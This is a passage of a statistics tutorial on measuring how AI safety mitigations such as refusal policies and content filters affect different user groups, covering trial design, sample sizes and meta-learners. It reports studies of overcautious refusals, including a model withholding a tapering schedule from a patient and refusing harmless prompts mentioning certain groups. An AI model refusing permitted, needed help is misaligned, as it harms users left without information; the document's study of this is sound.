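# Estimating how an AI safety mitigation's effect differs between user groups with T-, X- and doubly robust learners, and how far the estimates withstand model error

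## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

A mitigation is a measure that companies running chatbots or online platforms use to reduce harm to their users. Examples include a refusal policy, which sets which requests a chatbot declines; a content filter, which hides or blocks some of the text that passes through a service; and a safety fine-tune, which is further training meant to make a model's answers safer. Companies usually test a mitigation in a randomised trial, also called an A/B test. They give the mitigation to a random subset of users, change nothing for the rest, and compare the harm rates of the two arms.

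That comparison yields an average over everyone in the trial, and an average can improve while some people become worse off. Statisticians call differences in a treatment's effect between people heterogeneous treatment effects, and have long studied them in medicine and the social sciences, where the treatment may be a drug or a job-training scheme. Much of the recent work uses machine learning. One family of methods, the meta-learners, uses ordinary prediction models to estimate who gains and who loses. It includes the T-learner, the X-learner and the doubly robust learner. Before using any of them, an analyst has to specify which effect to estimate and what must be true of the data for the estimate to be meaningful.

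### A policy that helps on average

Suppose a chatbot operator tests a stricter policy for refusing questions about medication. It randomly assigns half its users to the stricter policy, leaves the other half on the old one, and records which users come to harm. One user in five has a long-term illness.

| Users | Share | Harm, old policy | Harm, stricter policy | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
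| No long-term illness | 80% | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| Long-term illness | 20% | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 10% | 8.8% | −1.2 points |

The bottom row is the sum 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 6 = −1.2, and an operator that looked only at that row would deploy the policy. For every million users, the policy prevents 24,000 cases of harm among healthy users and adds 12,000 among ill users, who manage medication every day and no longer get the answers they need.

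Something like this mechanism appears in real models. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gives language models the same clinical problems in two wordings, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one case the patient has taken the tranquilliser alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left, and can find nobody to prescribe more; stopping abruptly can cause seizures. In five runs with each wording, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave the psychiatrist a tapering schedule and always declined to give the patient one, though it warned the patient against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription. The benchmark scores omission harm (a reply leaves out what the person needs) separately from commission harm (a reply contains something dangerous). The invented operator has to count both, because a trial that counted only commission harm could easily record the stricter policy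 as an improvement for ill users too. The benchmark is limited evidence for the example, because it compares two wordings of a problem rather than one model with and without a policy. Gringras also chose scenarios in which caution and usefulness conflict, so the results don't show how often they conflict for ordinary users.

Companies publish few trials of their mitigations, and fewer still that test whether effects differ between groups. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials of a content filter on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. It found no change in how much people visited, read or posted in either trial. For the earlier trial, it also compared users grouped by how often they had visited, whether they had posted, and whether they had seen offensive comments before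 the trial, and found no strong support for different effects between groups. This is a reasonable check on a null average effect, but a weak one, because the filter in that trial removed only 12% of views of offensive comments, which left little effect to vary. The outcomes also measured only behaviour, so they could miss users who kept visiting the site at the same rate while faring worse on it.

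### Potential outcomes and the averages built from them

The standard definition of a mitigation's effect uses two potential outcomes for each user. Y(1) is the user's outcome with the mitigation, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Here, each equals 1 if the user is harmed and 0 if not. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the mitigation prevents a harm, +1 if it causes one, and 0 if it makes no difference.

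The effects that analysts report are averages of this difference, and they vary only in whose differences go into the average. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write them all as one formula:

τ(V) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V]

Here E stands for an average, and the bar means "among users who share the value of V". If V is empty, the formula gives the average effect, −1.2 points in the example. If V is membership of a named group, it gives the group average treatment effect, or GATE: −3 points for the healthy and +6 for the ill. If V is X, the full list of characteristics on record for a user before the trial, it gives the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

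τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

If the operator's records show only whether a user is ill, the CATE and the GATE take the same two values. They can differ once X includes more characteristics. Suppose the records also show which ill users take a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and that these are a quarter of the ill. For them harm rises from 10% to 28%, and for the other three quarters it rises from 10% to 12%. The CATE now takes the values +18 and +2 within the ill group, while the GATE for the group stays at +6, because 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 2 = 6. A GATE is the average of the CATE over the group's members, and the overall effect is the average of the GATEs weighted by group size. Averaging loses detail, but estimating the more detailed effects takes more data. The average effect is a single number, whereas the CATE is an unknown function that gets harder to learn, as Bi and colleagues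 point out, with every characteristic added to X. The users with an effect of +18 are 5% of the total, and a real operator may not know in advance to look for them.

### Why nobody can observe one user's effect

The CATE is itself an average over users with the same recorded characteristics. We cannot observe the effect on a particular person, because that person either got the mitigation or did not, and we see only one of the two potential outcomes. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual name for this, "the fundamental problem of causal inference". Trying both policies on the same person in successive weeks does not solve it, because by the second week the person has already read one set of answers and their health has changed.

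Unlike a doctor, a chatbot operator can run a logged message through both policies and compare the replies, but it still observes only one outcome. The user read, answered and acted on one of the replies, so the operator can only guess what they would have done with the other.

The gap matters for any claim about how many people a mitigation hurts. Among 100 ill users in the example, 10 come to harm under the old policy and 16 under the stricter one. The same 10 might come to harm under both policies, with the stricter one harming 6 more, or the stricter policy might spare all 10 and harm 16 different people. Both cases produce identical trial data, however large the trial. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that, outside degenerate cases, no data can determine the share of people a change makes worse off, and derives the tightest range that the data allow. For the ill users that range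 is 6% to 16%, and the two cases above are its endpoints.

From the bottom row of the table alone, the share of all users newly harmed could be anything from 0 to 8.8%, so the trial would be compatible with a policy that hurts nobody. Recording illness rules this out, because splitting users by illness raises the lower bound to 0.2 × 6% = 1.2%, though the upper bound stays the same. A positive GATE therefore proves that the policy harms some members of the group, but a negative GATE does not prove that it harms none. Among healthy users, anywhere from 0 to 7% could be newly harmed even though their average falls by 3 points.

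### What has to hold for the data to identify the effect

Let A be 1 for users who get the mitigation and 0 for the rest, and let Y be the outcome that the operator records. What the operator can compute is a difference in recorded harm between similar users in the two arms. That difference equals the CATE,

τ(x) = E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x],

only under four assumptions.

The assumption of no unmeasured common causes means that, among users with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else affects both who gets the mitigation and who comes to harm. Suppose the operator had not randomised, and the stricter policy had gone to 80% of ill users and 20% of healthy ones, perhaps because ill users ask about drugs more often and so trigger it. Half the people under the stricter policy would then be ill, and their overall harm rate would be 11.5%, midway between the two groups'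 rates of 7% and 16%. Under the old policy it would be 10%. The policy therefore appears to raise harm by 1.5 percentage points in the raw comparison, although it lowers harm by 1.2 points across the whole user base. An operator who has recorded illness can compare the policies separately among ill and healthy users and recover the right answer. Without that record, no learner can correct the comparison, and the operator cannot detect the problem from the data, because the assumption is, as Chernozhukov and colleagues put it, "fundamentally untestable".

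Overlap means every kind of user has a real chance of being in either arm. If the law required the operator to apply the stricter policy to everyone under 18, there would be no minors under the old policy to compare with, and any estimate of the effect on minors would have to be extrapolated from adults. Overlap can hold well enough for the user base as a whole but fail inside a small group, which matters here because looking for group differences means estimating effects within small groups.

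No interference means that one user's outcome does not depend on which arm another user is in. Vaccination is the classic violation, since vaccinated people also protect the unvaccinated. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a less visible violation in tests of recommendation algorithms, where both arms feed a common pool of training data, so behaviour under the new algorithm changes what the old one recommends. The paper calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias". An operator that retrains one shared safety classifier on conversations from both arms risks the same bias, because the old-policy arm drifts towards the new policy and the measured effect will probably shrink.

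The last assumption is that there is one version of the treatment, so that "got the stricter policy" means the same thing for everyone who got it. This is never literally true for a language model, because it samples its replies at random. One user may get a flat refusal while another gets a partial answer and a pharmacist's number. Small differences in wording can also matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and that merely paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. They list three ways to handle this, which are to define the treatment more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across versions, or accept an average over the versions. A trial of a mitigation normally has to take the average. The treatment is then the policy as deployed,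 including the range of replies it produces. If ill users ask longer questions and so get more flat refusals, that is part of the policy's effect on them. If the operator updates the underlying model halfway through, the trial has mixed two treatments, and its result may not describe either one.

Randomisation ensures that assignment to the mitigation and a user's health have no unmeasured common causes, because assignment depends only on a coin toss. It also ensures overlap, provided every kind of user can be assigned to either arm. It does not rule out interference between users or multiple versions of the mitigation. These guarantees hold only for the arms as originally assigned. If users who meet a refusal leave before their outcomes are recorded, and the analyst drops them, the users who remain in the two arms are no longer comparable.

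### The propensity score and the outcome models

Three functions of the recorded characteristics connect the data to the effect. The notation follows *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020).

- The propensity score π(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x) is the probability that a user with characteristics x gets the mitigation.
- The outcome model μ₁(x) = E[Y | X = x, A = 1] is the harm rate among such users with the mitigation.
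- The outcome model μ₀(x) = E[Y | X = x, A = 0] is their harm rate without it.

In the trial, π(x) is 0.5 for everybody, and the operator knows this because it assigned users at random. In the version without randomisation, π(x) is 0.8 for the ill and 0.2 for the healthy, and an analyst would have to estimate it. For ill users, μ₁ is 0.16 and μ₀ is 0.10, so under the four assumptions their CATE, μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), is 0.06. An analyst can also use the propensity score to estimate the CATE, by giving more weight in each arm to the kinds of user it has too few of.

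Statisticians call these nuisance functions, and the fitted versions nuisance models, because the analysis needs them only to estimate the effect. An analyst can tune μ₁ and μ₀ until each predicts harm well and still get the effect badly wrong, because the effect is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the fitted models predict harm among the ill at 14% with the policy and 11% without, each is within two points of the true rate, but the estimated effect is 3 points instead of 6.

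### A high harm rate is not a large effect

The users most at risk may not be the ones a mitigation affects most. Risk is the level of harm under the old policy, μ₀(x), and the effect is the change in that level. In the running example, both groups start at 10%, so even a perfect model of risk could not separate them, yet the new policy lowers harm in one and raises it in the other. Groups with different risks can also have the same effect. A group of new users whose harm falls from 30% to 27% has three times the risk of the healthy group but the same effect, −3 points.

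Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, measured how poorly targeting can work when risk is mistaken for effect. They analysed trials of reminders to renew financial aid applications, covering more than 53,000 New York college students. In the first year the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. When only some students could get reminders, choosing those least likely to file did very poorly. The reminders worked best on students with a middling likelihood of filing, who apparently needed only a prompt. A safety policy may not show the same pattern, but the study shows that risk can't be assumed to stand in for effect without checking.

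Whether a mitigation's effect differs between groups can depend on the scale. If a policy removed 30% of harm in every group, a group with a 10% harm rate would drop by 3 percentage points and a group with a 30% rate by 9, so the effect would differ in points but be equal in proportion. The CATE and GATE as defined above are in points, which is the right unit for counting people. An analyst who claims that a mitigation "works better" for some group should name the scale.

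Operators most often run into the confusion after launch, when everyone is on the new policy and a dashboard shows harm at 16% among the ill and 7% among the healthy. Both figures are values of μ₁. The gap would be the same if the rate among the ill had always been 16% and the policy had no effect on them. Only data from users still on the old policy can show whether the policy changed that rate.

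## Setting up the comparison: treatment, groups, outcome and sample size

An operator who keeps some traffic on the old policy has to decide whether to randomize users, conversations or individual prompts. This choice determines which effect the trial measures, and no learner can recover a different one afterwards.

### What to randomise

Most operators assign each user to one arm for the whole trial, which *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes as the usual gold standard for online services. This design measures the effect of a policy over weeks, including what users do after a refusal, such as rewording the question, searching elsewhere or giving up on the chatbot. This longer-term effect is normally the one that matters, because harm from a missing answer about medication, for example, may take days to appear.

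An operator can instead assign each new conversation to an arm separately. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tested software agents this way, for two to three weeks per comparison, and the same user could meet several variants. Because each person can supply data to both arms, the experiment needs fewer users. But an ill user whom the stricter policy refuses may open a new conversation, be assigned the old policy and get the answer. The user's later health then can't be attributed to either arm. Assigning by conversation therefore suits outcomes that are complete when the conversation ends, such as whether a reply contained something dangerous.

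Assigning treatment by single prompt further narrows which effect the experiment can estimate. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, distinguish the effect of deploying a policy from the effect of one message at a given point in a conversation. Randomising the next reply identifies only the effect of that message, and only at the points where replies were randomised.

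The best unit to randomise depends on the mitigation. For a refusal policy, a prompt-level trial measures the effect of a single refusal, while a user-level trial also includes the effect of users learning which questions are not worth asking. A filter that checks each message separately is easy to switch on and off by prompt, but users adapt to filters too, and a prompt-level trial would miss that adaptation. If the filter removes a post for every reader at once, the operator can only randomise posts, and trials that randomise items usually have less power than trials that randomise users. A safety fine-tune changes every reply, so switching models between prompts would produce conversations in which two models take turns. No user will have such conversations after launch, so the operator should assign a fine-tune by user, or at least by conversation.

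Whatever the unit, the trial identifies only the effect of the assignment. Fresh and Shin illustrate this with a therapist and an internet troll, both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation and the troll escalates it, so the same assignment produces two very different conversations. Similarly, within the stricter arm, comparing users who were refused with users who were not mostly compares people who ask different things.

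Operators who suspect that users affect one another can randomise in two layers. In a Chinese hospital trial with more than 10,000 outpatient visits, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) first randomised physicians, then offered a chatbot to half the patients of the chosen physicians. Patients without the chatbot fared the same whether or not their physician also saw patients who had it, so there was no sign of spillover. A chatbot operator could similarly randomise schools, then pupils within the chosen schools.

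### Groups fixed before the mitigation acts

Groups must be defined by characteristics recorded before the mitigation could affect them. This rules out using the messages users send during the trial, even though they contain a lot of information. Suppose an operator wants to know how a stricter policy affects distressed users, and counts anyone who sends an upset message during the trial as distressed. Each arm has 1,000 users, half of them frail, with a 20% risk of harm, and half robust, with a 4% risk. The stricter policy changes nobody's risk, but its refusals annoy people. Under the old policy, 250 frail users send an upset message. Under the stricter policy, all 500 frail users and 250 robust users do. The expected harm rate among users counted as distressed therefore falls from 20% to about 15%, which makes the policy look protective when it has no effect on harm.

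| Harmed users | Old policy | Stricter policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent an upset message | 50 of 250 (20%) | 110 of 750 (14.7%) |
| Did not | 70 of 750 (9.3%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |
| Everyone | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

The policy has no effect on anyone, yet it appears to cut harm by 5.3 points in both groups. The refusals moved robust users into the upset group and frail users out of the calm one, so neither row compares similar sets of users.

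*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) shows that this bias can take any direction and any size, and that it extends to characteristics nobody measured. The paper also found the mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals. Conditioning on a variable is safe if the treatment leaves it unchanged for everyone (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023), but an operator can rarely be sure of that for anything a user types after assignment.

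In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a bot or play word games for 21 days. They measured loneliness on the first day, before participants knew their task, so an analyst could compare effects on lonelier and less lonely people. They could measure how humanlike people found the bot only after people had used it. That score is partly a result of the treatment, so it can't define a group for comparing the arms.

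Asking people questions before an experiment can also change how they respond to it, and some of these effects last for weeks (Blackwell et al.). A question about long-term illness just before a trial of medication refusals might well prompt people to ask about their medication. Using existing records avoids this, as does surveying people some months earlier.

Sometimes the group of interest is defined by how users would respond to the treatment, such as users who would reword their question if the policy refused it. The method in *Post-treatment problems* (2025) gives a range for the treatment effect in such a group, even when the researcher can observe the response only in the treated arm.

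### An outcome that covers everyone

Harm should be measured across all assigned users over a fixed period, whether or not they got an answer or kept using the service. If an operator measures harm per answered request instead, a stricter policy can look better simply because it declines the hardest requests. Coppock (2019) describes the equivalent problem in a study that emailed US election officials under different names. Officials answered 70.5% of emails from non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from Latino names, and the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. That comparison covered only emails that got a reply, and the name had affected which ones did.

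Engagement is easy to log but is a poor substitute for harm as an outcome. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used public logs to compare conversations in which the same model had refused or answered near-identical prompts, and recorded whether the user wrote again. For GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals appeared to make users more likely to continue, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Of the non-empty messages after a refusal, 78% were attempts to retry or escalate the refused request, which a dashboard would have counted as engagement. Who rates harm, and how well, matters as much as what they rate, and a later section covers this.

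### Logging who would have met the mitigation

Most users never ask anything that a stricter policy treats differently. Suppose the two policies diverge for only 5% of users, and the stricter one lowers harm among them by 6 points. Across the whole trial the drop is 0.3 points, and the operator would need about 314,000 users to detect it. Comparing only the affected users requires about 785 of them, which means enrolling about 15,700 people, a twentieth as many. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives a matching rule of thumb that when 5% of people trigger an intervention, restricting the comparison to them cuts the variance of the estimate about twentyfold.

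The operator has to know which users in the old-policy arm made requests that the stricter policy would have refused. It can't identify them from the refusals they actually received, because the old policy refuses a different set of requests. It can instead log who they are as follows.

1. Run each message through both policies, in both arms, and show the user only the reply from the assigned one.
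2. Mark a user as triggered at the first message on which the two policies decide differently.
3. Compare harm between the arms among triggered users, from that moment to the end of the period.
4. Multiply the result by the share of users who triggered, to get the effect over everyone.

The word "first" in step 2 keeps the comparison fair because users in both arms have had the same treatment until the policies diverge, so their arm cannot have influenced whether they trigger. After that, their conversations differ, and any later trigger is partly a result of the policy. For step 3, *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) favours counting everything a triggered user does from then on, including on days without a trigger, which suits cases where harm is delayed.

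*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) sets out the method's two assumptions: assignment does not affect who triggers, and the mitigation does not affect users who don't. Refusal policies and filters can come close to meeting both. A fine-tune usually fails the second because it also changes the wording of ordinary replies. The operator can partly check the first by testing whether the ratio of triggered users between arms matches the assignment ratio. Deng and colleagues warn that complicated triggers often fail this check and make the analysis untrustworthy. An operator comparing groups should also run the check within each group.

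Running two policies on every message takes a lot of compute. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, tested a less demanding approach at Amazon, checking only a random sample of events for triggers. This cut the standard error by 36%, about as much as making the trial two and a half times larger, with no detectable bias. However, their method uses many page views to estimate how often each product triggers, and a chatbot user who sends three messages a week provides far fewer events to sample.

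If the mitigation is a feature that users switch on, such as a parental filter, nobody can log who in the comparison arm would have switched it on. Deng and colleagues address this by using people in the treated arm who declined the feature. The feature cannot have affected them, so any difference between them and similar people in the comparison arm is noise, which the analyst can subtract. In one real trial, this cut the variance by a factor of 60.

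Trigger logs also help explain why a mitigation's effect differs between groups. If 10% of ill users and 2% of healthy users trigger a refusal, and a refusal raises harm by 5 points among those users in both groups, the GATEs are 0.5 and 0.1 points. The whole difference comes from the share of each group that triggers a refusal. An operator that knows this would check which questions the policy refuses before checking whether ill people react differently to refusals.

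### When the group labels are wrong

Operators often have to predict the user characteristics they care about. Many users never state their age, for example, or state it falsely. Suppose that 20% of users are under 18, and that a mitigation raises harm among them by 6 points but lowers it among adults by 3. A classifier flags 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults. Two thirds of the flagged users are then minors, so the measured effect in the flagged group is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−3) = +3 points. Among unflagged users, 5% of whom are minors, it is −2.5 points. The measured gap between the two groups is therefore 5.5 points, compared with a true gap of 9 between minors and adults.

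In general, if the errors are unrelated to the effect,

measured gap = (share of flagged users who are minors + share of unflagged users who are adults − 1) × true gap.

Here the factor is 0.67 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.61. An operator that has verified the ages of a random sample can estimate this factor and divide the measured gap by it. The measured gap keeps its sign as long as the classifier does better than chance.

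The effect measured in the flagged group isn't protected in this way, and with the same classifier its error grows as minors become a smaller share of users. If minors were 5% of users instead of 20%, they would make up only 30% of the flagged group, and the measured effect there would be −0.3 points. The mitigation would appear to reduce harm to minors slightly, when it actually raises it by 6 points.

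Real errors are usually related to the effect. An adult misclassified as a teenager probably writes like one and asks similar questions, so the mitigation may affect that adult more like a teenager. The gap can then shrink by less than the formula implies, or by more if the minors the classifier misses are the ones most affected. An operator should also freeze the prediction before the trial, because if the classifier keeps updating it from new messages, the mitigation can change a user's predicted age.

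None of this matters if the operator only wants to know the effect on the predicted group, for example because a stricter mode will switch on for everyone the classifier flags. Reporting that effect as the effect on minors would be an error.

### Rollouts without full randomisation

Operators do not always randomise. Kireyev points out that a trial of a refusal policy means deliberately answering requests that the policy would refuse, and that companies that rent a model through a provider's interface cannot change its refusals. A trial raises less ethical concern when the comparison arm keeps the policy already in force, as in the running example.

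A staged rollout can be a randomised trial. If the operator picks 10% of users at random in the first week and 50% in the second, it knows the propensity score for each week. It must compare users within the same week, because harm rates drift. If the operator instead rolls out the mitigation country by country, or starts with people who have installed the latest version of the app, it has to estimate the propensity score from recorded characteristics and hope that these capture why some users got the mitigation first. Errors in that estimate can bias the result. In a country where everyone has the mitigation, there is no overlap because there are no untreated users to compare with.

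Opt-in mitigations are worse for this comparison because users choose whether to accept them. In the hospital trial, only 17% of patients with access to the chatbot used it, and they were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. Comparing users with non-users would have partly compared younger patients with older ones. But the trial randomised the offer of the chatbot, which allowed two sound estimates. The offer lowered the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. Dividing that by the take-up rate gives a reduction of about 27 points from using the chatbot, which applies only to the kind of patient who accepts the offer. An operator with an opt-in mitigation should likewise randomise the invitation.

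Kireyev's study estimates the propensity, here the chance of a refusal, from the content of the user's first message and a moderation score. It relies on randomness in the model's replies for the remaining variation in refusals. With Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjustment reduced the gap to 3 points, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave anyway. Overlap was a problem for the strictest model, Llama-2-13b-chat. It refused 68% of risky prompts, and the estimated chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of them, which left too few answered prompts for a precise estimate.

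### What is known about uneven refusals

Most of the evidence that refusals fall unevenly on groups comes from prompts that researchers wrote or generated, with no users involved. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each after a short biography of the supposed user. The model refused right-leaning political requests 76% of the time when the biography was liberal and 44% when it was conservative. For left-leaning requests, the figures were 40% and 68%. It also refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often when the persona was young, female or Asian-American. This last finding is less certain because the researchers used only five generated biographies per group, and refusal rates for such requests differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. They also acknowledge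 that the personas do not represent real people.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the pattern may have faded. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas on 16 models, with three tasks and nine paraphrases of each prompt. Personas affected refusals less in more capable models, and the choice of model also had a significant effect.

Other studies vary the group a prompt is about. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 templates for hateful requests, making 32,800 prompts. Among religions, the three models tested refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, collecting 7.1 million responses.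 Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata, a model built for Indian languages, produced harmful text for 9% of prompts attacking people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group. Across models, refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03), so a trial can't use the refusal rate as a stand-in for harm.

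These four studies measure how a model treats a described persona or a targeted group. They can suggest which groups to name in advance, but they can't show whether users who meet more refusals come to more harm, less harm or none. Simulating the users with another language model may not show this either. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such a simulated experiment is an observational study, even though the researcher controls who gets the treatment.

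*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did measure an effect on people. Its 480 participants rated 3,840 replies in five styles, from flat refusal to full compliance, while playing someone with a harmless or a malicious motive. Replies that gave general information without usable detail drew less than half the negative reaction of flat refusals. But the outcome was how participants felt about prewritten replies while playing a role, and they liked full compliance best even when playing someone malicious, so judging replies by satisfaction would have favoured the most dangerous ones. The sample was American and not balanced by demographic group, so it provides little evidence about group differences.

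The hospital trial involved real patients and real consequences, but it randomised access to a chatbot with its guardrails included, so it cannot isolate the guardrails' effect. Kireyev comes closest to measuring the effect of refusals on real users. The study covered 15 models, and in seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data, refusals significantly reduced the chance that a user wrote again, by 3 to 17 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in conversations selected for risky prompts, which hints that the effect depends on who is asking. Kireyev used a doubly robust estimator, but to estimate an average over refused conversations, and did not break the effect down by user group or measure harm.

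Searches of preprint servers and the web in December 2026 turned up no published study that applies a doubly robust learner to a language model's safety mitigation with real users. Related methods have been applied to similar problems. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used causal forests, another machine-learning method for estimating the CATE, in an experiment where people wrote about policy risks with an AI. Of several characteristics, only familiarity with the topic remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A tutorial from freeCodeCamp applies T- and X-learners to choosing prompts for a language model. Companies may well have run such analyses on their mitigations privately, but an operator planning a trial has no published group differences to use and has to base its plan on the smallest difference that would change its decision.

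### How many users a trial needs

Suppose harm is around 10%, so that the variance of the outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With N users split equally, each arm has N/2, and the difference between the two harm rates has variance 4 × 0.09 / N. To detect an effect of size δ with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, δ must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for N gives

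N = 4 × 0.09 × 2.8² / δ².

For a 3-point effect, δ is 0.03 and N is about 3,100.

A group that makes up a share q of users contributes only qN users, so the variance of its estimated effect is 1/q times that of the average effect. The variance of the difference between that group's effect and everyone else's is the sum of the two estimates' variances, or 1/q + 1/(1 − q) times that of the average effect. For a group of 20%, this factor is 5 + 1.25 = 6.25, which raises the required sample size to about 19,600.

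| What the trial should detect | Users needed |
| --- | --- |
| Average effect of 3 points | 3,100 |
| Effect of 3 points within a group of 20% | 15,700 |
| Difference of 3 points between a group of 20% and the rest | 19,600 |
| The same, with labels from the age classifier above | 45,700 |
| Difference of 3 points between a group of 5% and the rest | 66,100 |
| Difference of 1 point between a group of 20% and the rest | 176,600 |

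A trial just large enough to detect its average effect is therefore far too small to detect a difference of the same size between two groups, and a null result on group differences from such a trial is weak evidence that the groups respond alike. The medication example is unusual because the 9-point difference between its groups takes only about 2,200 users to detect, while the average effect of −1.2 points takes 19,600. An operator could learn that the policy affects ill and healthy users differently long before learning whether it helps on average. Effects in opposite directions produce this pattern, and an operator needs to detect these effects most.

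Several common conditions increase the sample size needed. A cautious operator that gives the mitigation to only 10% of users needs 2.8 times as many users in total as an even split would. Rare harms increase the number further. Detecting a 30% reduction takes about 34,500 users if the harm rate is 1%, against 3,100 if it is 10%. If the effect of interest is the effect on users who trigger the mitigation, the figures in the table count only those users, so a low trigger rate also raises the total. At a trigger rate of 5%, getting 19,600 triggered users means enrolling about 392,000.

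The formula also assumes that each row of data is a different person. Kireyev's data for GPT-3.5-turbo contained almost 30,000 risky conversations from about 10,000 users, some of whom returned repeatedly. Accounting for these repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times larger, so the conversations provided roughly as much information as 700 independent ones.

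## Estimating the effect with T-learners and X-learners

An operator who named a few groups before the trial can estimate each group's effect by subtracting the harm rate in one arm from the rate in the other. This doesn't work when the operator searches many recorded characteristics for the users whom a mitigation hurts. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million kinds of user, and most kinds will have nobody in at least one arm. To estimate the CATE, the operator then needs prediction models, which use data from similar users to fill in what is missing. Meta-learners work with almost any prediction method, such as logistic regression or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

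### Two models or one

The T-learner is the simplest of these recipes.

1. Fit an outcome model μ̂₁ on the users who got the mitigation. (The hat marks an estimate.)
2. Fit a second outcome model μ̂₀ on the users who did not.
3. For a user with characteristics x, subtract: τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

The "T" stands for "two". The name comes from Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, but the idea is older. Okasa (2022), in *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects*, traces it to marketing papers from 2002. If illness is the only recorded characteristic and each model is a plain average, the T-learner gives the same effects as the medication example, +6 points for the ill and −3 for the healthy.

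When the outcome is harmed or not harmed, the analyst has to subtract predicted probabilities rather than predicted labels. Many classifiers return labels by default, and at a harm rate of 10% they label nearly everyone "not harmed", so the estimated effect is zero for nearly everyone.

The S-learner fits a single model μ̂(x, a) to all users, with the arm included as one of the characteristics. The analyst uses the model to predict harm for each user twice, once with a set to 1 and once with a set to 0, and takes the difference as the estimated effect. Regularisation, which is any penalty or limit that keeps a model simple so that it doesn't fit noise, can distort this estimate. *A Tutorial Introduction to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Meta-learners* (Salditt, Eckes and Nestler, 2023) explains that a decision tree may never split on a variable that predicts the outcome poorly.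 If the tree never splits on the arm, the two predictions are identical and the estimated effect is exactly zero.

Whether a user is in the mitigation arm is usually a poor predictor of their outcome. In the medication example, splitting users by illness reduces the squared prediction error nine times as much as splitting them by arm, because the policy's opposite effects on the two groups nearly cancel. Real records also contain much stronger predictors, such as earlier harm, and a model with a limited number of splits will split on them first.

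Künzel and colleagues show this by reanalysing a Miami trial in which canvassers tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The final sample had 501 people, and the average effect was 0.22 on a tolerance scale, about three times its standard error. An S-learner built on random forests gave a much lower average, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. Earlier survey answers predicted later attitudes so well that the forest split mostly on them. The T-learner's estimates had the widest spread. An S-learner does well if the effect really is zero for most people, but it may also estimate no harm to any group only because the model made no use of the treatment arm.

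The choice of learner matters less when there is plenty of data and few characteristics. Künzel and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 38,218 Michigan voters received a letter listing their own and their neighbours' voting records, while 191,243 received nothing. With seven characteristics, the S- and T-learner estimates had a correlation of 0.99. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average, but the estimates were significantly negative for a small number of people who had voted only once in the previous five elections. Some of so many estimates will be negative by chance, but recipients of such letters have complained, so a backlash is plausible.

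### False differences from uneven smoothing

The T-learner's main weakness is that the analyst tunes each model to predict harm and never tunes the difference between their predictions. A flexible model has to smooth its predictions to avoid fitting noise, and more so when it has less data. When the two models smooth by different amounts, the difference between their predictions varies from user to user even if the mitigation's effect does not.

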